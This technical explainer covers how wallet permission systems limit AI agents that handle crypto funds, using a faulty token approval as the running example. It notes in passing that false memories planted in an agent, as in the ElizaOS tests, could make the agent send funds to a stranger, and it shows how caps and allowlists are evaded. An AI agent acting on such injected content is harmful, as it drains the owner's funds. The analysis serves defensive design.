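| Cap on transfers only | At most 100 USDC a day may leave the wallet | Allow | 5,000 USDC, plus any that arrives later |
| Cap that includes approvals | At most 100 USDC a day, counting approvals in full | Deny | Nothing |
| List of allowed contracts | Only the USDC contract and the vault | Allow | 5,000 USDC, plus any that arrives later |
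| Contract, function and arguments | Approve only the vault, for at most 100 USDC | Deny | Nothing |

A cap of 100 USDC a day doesn't limit the operator's daily losses to that amount if it counts only transfers. An approval moves no tokens, so it adds nothing to the day's total and the cap doesn't block it.

The *Caveats reference* in the documentation for MetaMask, a popular crypto wallet, includes a rule that limits how much a token balance can fall. The faulty approval passes because it leaves the balance at 5,000 USDC. Adding a rule that vault shares must arrive wouldn't help if an older allowance let the deposit succeed.

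A cap on ether is even weaker against this call. The sample policy in Coinbase's *Policy Engine* has one rule that accepts any transaction sending up to 1 ETH, followed by another that accepts up to 2 ETH for one named address. A token approval sends no ether, so the 1 ETH rule accepts it whatever the target. Coinbase applies the first rule that matches, so adding a strict rule about approvals at the end of this policy would give no protection.

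Some caps do count approvals. Coinbase has a separate criterion for the dollar value of the assets a transaction transfers or exposes. Circle counts the full amount of each approval toward the limits on its agent wallets, which default to 100 USDC a month. With a limit of 100 USDC, either should deny the faulty approval.

An attacker could respond by requesting an approval of only 100 USDC. Coinbase applies its dollar criterion to each transaction separately, so 50 such approvals could expose the whole wallet. Circle also has daily, weekly and monthly limits, so the attacker would soon reach one of them. Coinbase ignores the dollar criterion on test networks, so an operator can't test it there before relying on it.

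The list of allowed contracts fails because it checks only which contract the agent calls. To let the agent make deposits, an operator normally has to allow the USDC contract, and the list then permits approvals for any spender. Circle warns about this in its documentation. The first sample allowlist in Coinbase's *EVM Policies* includes the USDC contract on Base and does not check spenders.

Leaving the USDC contract off the list would block both the faulty approval and the correct one. A contract list is still useful against a plugin that redirects the deposit call to an unknown contract.

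A policy for the vault deposit example needs to allow just two calls:

- On the USDC contract, "approve", if the spender is the vault and the amount is at most 100 USDC.
- On the vault, "deposit", if the amount is at most 100 USDC and the receiver of the shares is the user's wallet.

The faulty approval fails both conditions on the first call, the amount and the spender. If the wallet checked only the amount, an attacker could still take 100 USDC with a smaller approval. Only the spender check blocks approvals for the wrong contract at any amount. The receiver also matters, because a plugin could name the correct spender and then assign the vault shares to someone else.

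### Example rules in existing systems

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, which can sign anything. The owner can limit an agent's power with a smart account, a contract that holds the funds and runs its own checks, or with a wallet service that checks each request before signing.

| System | Example rule | Who enforces it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMask delegation | The agent may approve only the vault, for exactly 100 USDC | Contracts on the blockchain | Increase a counter that the delegation depends on |
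| Session key | Until Friday, the key may deposit up to 100 USDC in the vault | The smart account's own code | Remove the key or let it expire |
| Safe with Zodiac Roles | A "depositor" role may approve only the vault | A Roles contract attached to the Safe | Remove the agent from the role |
| Coinbase spend permission | The agent may take 10 USDC every 7 days | The Spend Permission Manager contract | Send that contract a revocation |
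| Coinbase wallet policy | On Base, transfer at most 10,000 USDC at a time | Coinbase | Replace the policy with one that rejects everything |

None of these revocations cancels token approvals the agent has already made, and neither does uninstalling a plugin. MetaMask offers a rule that lets an agent cancel approvals and do nothing else, so an operator could use a second agent that can't spend to cancel the first one's approvals.

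### MetaMask delegations

In MetaMask's system, the owner signs a delegation, a message that names the agent's account and sets limits on what the agent may do. According to MetaMask's *Delegation*, the agent uses it by sending it with the proposed call to a contract called the Delegation Manager, which verifies the owner's signature. Other contracts, called caveat enforcers, check the call against the limits before it runs and can check the result afterwards.

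Two proposed Ethereum standards cover this process. ERC-7710 defines how an agent uses a delegation, and ERC-7715 defines how an application asks the user's wallet for one. Xia and colleagues compare six permission standards and classify five, including these two, as drafts. Wallets can already use a draft, but its interface may still change.

MetaMask's *Use the function call scope* uses USDC approvals as its example. In the simplest version, the agent may call "approve" on the USDC contract with any arguments, which would allow the faulty approval. A stricter version checks the amount, and the strictest requires the entire calldata to match, including the spender.

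The enforcer finds an argument by its position. The function identifier takes up bytes 0 to 3 of the calldata, the spender starts at byte 4 and the amount starts at byte 36. MetaMask's stricter examples require an amount of zero, so the agent can only cancel approvals. For the vault deposit, the operator would instead require the vault's address at byte 4 and 100,000,000 at byte 36.

This kind of check supports only one function per delegation, so the deposit needs its own. The deposit call has the amount at byte 4 and the receiver at byte 36, the reverse of the approval's order, so an operator who copied the approval's positions would compare the wrong values.

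A delegation without limits gives the agent unbounded authority, according to MetaMask. An "open" delegation doesn't name an agent, so anyone who obtains it can use it. An agent that passes its authority to another agent can add limits but can't remove any.

### Session keys and roles

A session key is a separate private key that has limited permissions and often expires. The agent signs with it, and the owner's main key stays where the agent can't reach it. Malware like ClawHavoc's could still steal the session key, but the thief could do only what the key permits.

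ERC-7715 permissions work in a similar way. The user grants the permission to a session account, which then acts for the user. TokenPocket, another wallet, tells developers to check that the session account's address and the chain match those in the permission. This check would stop an agent from mistakenly using a Base permission on Ethereum.

Users don't always have to move their money to a new account to get these features, because Ethereum's Pectra upgrade lets an ordinary account adopt the code of a smart account. But the original private key still gives full control of the account, so the limits protect the owner only if the agent never has access to that key.

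Safe is a smart account that usually requires signatures from several owners, which suits a company or a group with shared funds. The Zodiac Roles add-on lets an agent make certain transactions without those signatures. The owners create a role that lists the contracts and functions the agent may call and sets conditions on the arguments. A role that checks the spender would deny the faulty approval, but one that allows every call to the USDC contract would accept it.

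The owners can also give a role an allowance that refills, such as 100 USDC a day. Changing the role requires the owners' signatures, so a deceived agent can't give itself more power.

### Coinbase spend permissions

Spend permissions limit the loss without checking the spender. The user's smart account lets another account, such as the agent's, take up to a set amount of one token in each period. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* gives the example of 10 USDC every 7 days. The Spend Permission Manager contract tracks the total taken in each period and rejects any transfer that would exceed the limit.

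The agent has its own wallet and can't make the user's account call other contracts. Suppose the user allows the agent 100 USDC a week. The agent transfers that amount to its own wallet and tries to deposit it from there. If the plugin returns the faulty approval, the wrong spender can take the 100 USDC in the agent's wallet but not the other 4,900 USDC, which is still in the user's account.

The unlimited approval would stay in effect, so the spender could also take the next week's 100 USDC when it arrived, unless the user noticed the first loss and revoked the spend permission before then. Base notes that a revoked permission can never become valid again, so the user would have to create a new one to restore the agent's access.

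A permission limited by token, amount and period may be the best option for someone who doesn't want to read calldata. The user chooses those limits and doesn't need to know which contracts the agent will use. This kind of permission doesn't suit an agent that has to deposit thousands of dollars at once, because the amount allowed would have to be just as large.

### Policies that a service enforces

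Coinbase's wallet policies apply to wallets whose keys Coinbase manages. Coinbase evaluates the policy in secure hardware and signs the transaction only if a rule accepts it. If a policy exists and none of its rules match, Coinbase rejects the request.

One of Coinbase's sample policies accepts USDC transfers on Base of up to 10,000 USDC each. It allows only the "transfer" function, so the faulty approval would fail. But it doesn't restrict the recipient, so an attacker who planted a false memory, as in the ElizaOS tests, could still make the agent send all 5,000 USDC to a stranger. To allow vault deposits, an operator has to add a rule for approvals that restricts both the spender and the amount, which the policy system supports.

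Programs can also ask Coinbase to sign an arbitrary hash. Signing a transaction means signing its hash, so this option can bypass all the other rules. An agent could request a signature on the hash of the faulty approval, and Coinbase would have no contents to check. The operator can therefore only accept all hashes or reject all of them. An agent that makes vault deposits doesn't need to sign hashes, so the operator should reject them.

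Circle divides its rules into contract rules, which match the contract the agent calls, and recipient rules. For USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, a recipient rule also matches the spender in an approval. The operator in the vault deposit example would put the USDC contract and the vault on the contract list and allow only the vault as a recipient. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each new rule, which is a good safeguard unless the agent can read the operator's email.

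Revoking a MetaMask delegation takes power away from the agent, but deleting a wallet policy removes the limits on what the agent can do. In an emergency, an operator should switch to a policy that rejects every request or disable the agent's credentials.

A service can check things a contract can't easily check, such as market prices, and Coinbase's policies also cover Solana. But a service's rules apply only to requests that go through it. Circle states that a spender can use an existing allowance without going through Circle's system. Rules in a contract keep working even if the company that wrote them closes, although a bug in the contract can be just as damaging as a fault at the company.

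### New code at an allowed address

The argument rule depends on the vault's address, and the code behind an address can change. Many contracts are upgradeable. Users know the address of a proxy, which holds the balances but runs code stored at a second address. An administrator can point the proxy to different code at another address.

If someone turned the vault into a malicious contract this way, the rule would still allow it. The new code could take the 100 USDC already in the vault and, as with LI.FI's router, spend what remained of an earlier approval.

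Coinbase's criteria for Ethereum transactions don't include a check for changed code. A policy could include one in principle, because the state in Xia and colleagues' function includes the address of the proxy's current code. The operator's software could save that address during the audit and deny later calls if it changed.

This check would have missed LI.FI's faulty adapter, since LI.FI added the adapter to its router's list without replacing the router's code. The software would have to monitor that list as well. The check also can't undo approvals made before an upgrade. Refusing all upgradeable contracts isn't realistic, because the USDC contract is upgradeable.

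### Batched calls

If an agent puts the approval and the deposit in one batch, a policy has to check each call inside it. A policy that checks only the outer call will match it to a familiar batching contract and won't detect the wrong spender in the approval.

Checking the inner calls by position is difficult because the length of one call in a batch can change where the next one begins. MetaMask calls using its position check on variable-length data "tedious and error-prone" and recommends against it. Its alternative is a rule that fixes the target, ether value and calldata of every call in the batch. This would allow only the intended approval and deposit, but the operator would need a new rule to deposit a different amount, such as 101 USDC.

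The policy must also add up the amounts across calls. Two approvals of 60 USDC for different spenders are each under a 100 USDC limit, but together they exceed it.

Mistakes of this kind occur in real wallet code. Xia and colleagues describe the security company Quantstamp's audit of a smart account with session keys. The code checked the token spending limit before the calls ran and did not account for changes between them, so a session key could use a sequence of calls to get past the limit and drain the account. Another flaw gave all session keys the same permissions, so limiting one agent more strictly than another would not have worked.

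Xia and colleagues conclude that no tools yet exist to prove that a combination of permission modules is safe. They suggest adapting model checking, which checks every state a system can reach for rule violations. For now, an operator can at least test the forbidden batches as well as the allowed ones on a copy of the chain.

MetaMask's *Delegation Manager* describes execution modes that either continue or stop the rest of a batch when one delegation fails. For a vault deposit, the operator should choose a mode that stops, so that a failed deposit also cancels the bad approval.

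### Delegatecall

In an ordinary call, the vault's code runs with the vault's authority and can change only the vault's records. Ethereum's delegatecall instruction instead runs another contract's code with the authority of the account that makes the call. If a smart account uses delegatecall, the other contract's code can spend the account's tokens and change its settings.

A plugin could describe such a call as a harmless request to a helper contract. The helper's code could then approve the wrong spender, and the USDC contract would record a valid approval from the user's account. A policy that checked only the helper's address and function would not examine the approval's arguments. The user could lose everything in the account, because the code could also install a new owner or switch off the policy.

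According to Ethereum's text of ERC-7710, an earlier version allowed only single calls. Its developers switched to an interface that can also support batches and delegatecall, and they recommend thorough security audits for applications that use it.

Smart accounts have legitimate uses for delegatecall. Safe, for example, uses it to run batches through a helper contract called MultiSend. Zodiac Roles doesn't let a role use delegatecall unless the owners turn it on for that function, and it can unpack a MultiSend batch to check each call separately. An agent that only makes vault deposits should have no other delegatecall permission. If it needs another, the helper contract it calls shouldn't be upgradeable.

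### Simulation as an automatic check

Simulating a transaction can reveal an approval inside a batch or a delegatecall, which a rule that checks call arguments may miss. The wallet could simulate every transaction and refuse to sign if the result showed an allowance for a spender not on the operator's list.

ERC-7710 also recommends that applications simulate a call, but only to check whether the agent's delegation permits it. The faulty approval would pass this check under a broad delegation, because the call would succeed.

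The simulation's prediction can also be wrong if conditions change before the actual transaction. According to the standard, a delegation may become invalid in that interval. A contract can also start behaving differently after a certain time, or its administrator can upgrade it.

MetaMask's checks after execution avoid the time gap because they are part of the real transaction and can cancel it. But its documented balance rules don't examine allowances. A developer could write an enforcer that does, but it would have to know which spender to check. The ERC-20 standard has a function to look up one spender's allowance, but none to list all spenders. A simulation can find unknown spenders by reading the approval events that tokens normally record.

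Simulation therefore works best alongside a rule that restricts the call's arguments. If the simulation shows an allowance going to a different spender than the rule specifies, the wallet should refuse to sign.

### The case for broader permissions

Narrow rules take work to maintain. An agent that chooses among ten vaults on each of three blockchains may need thirty approved spenders, and someone has to check each address. Each of Circle's lists covers one blockchain. To add an address, the operator has to reset the rules on that blockchain and re-enter the ones worth keeping. Pausing the agent during that change would be wise.

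Strict rules also block some legitimate transactions, as the fixed allowlist did in Ghosh's simulations. A refusal may only make a trading agent miss an opportunity, but it could stop an agent managing a loan from adding collateral through a new route in time to prevent a liquidation. Operators who run into too many refusals may well give the agent an unrestricted key.

Complicated rules can contain mistakes, as the Quantstamp audit found. Xia and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 10.2% of wallet contracts on the blockchain were vulnerable. A simple wallet with a small balance could therefore be safer than one with a large balance and elaborate permissions.

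These are good reasons to allow a wide range of contracts when the balance is small. An agent with an unrestricted key and 100 USDC can lose only 100 USDC, as long as nobody refills the wallet without checking it first. An agent that can reach the full 5,000 USDC should have a rule that limits spenders and amounts. If it needs a contract that the rule doesn't cover, it can ask a person for approval, so that person reviews only the exceptions.

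### What the surveys and Consensys recommend

Algithami sorts systems by how much authority the agent has, from reading data, to delegated execution, to signing on its own. The survey compares more than 20 systems, including their permissions and recovery options, and proposes two common formats to fill the gaps it found.

The first is a Transaction Intent Schema, a precise statement of what the user wants. For the vault deposit, it could contain the chain, the vault, the amount and the receiver. The wallet could then compare the plugin's calldata with this statement. That would reveal whether a builder had changed the spender, but not whether the model had already put the wrong vault in the statement.

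The other format, a Policy Decision Record, would document why a system allowed or denied a transaction. An operator could learn from it, for example, that the 1 ETH rule had accepted a USDC approval. That would help the operator correct the policy but wouldn't recover any money.

On 9 March 2026, Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, responded to a request from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for comments on securing AI agents. In its summary of the letter, Consensys (2026) argues that the main risk is abuse of the authority people give to agents. It adds that an agent can do damage with legitimate permissions just by being wrong, which applies to a misconfigured plugin as well as an attack.

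Consensys asked NIST to treat an agent with unrestricted control of a key differently from one with limited, revocable permissions. It also favors transaction simulation, policy checks and open standards. Consensys worries that only large companies could meet rules written without input from open-source developers.

The company has an interest in this advice, since MetaMask markets limited delegations and uses the open standards that the letter promotes. The distinction is still sensible, because an owner can revoke a delegation but can't take back a stolen private key. However, a wallet with a transfer cap and a list of allowed contracts would count as limited and revocable, and it could still lose all 5,000 USDC to the faulty approval. NIST's guidance would also need to require a check on who receives each approval and how much it lets them spend.
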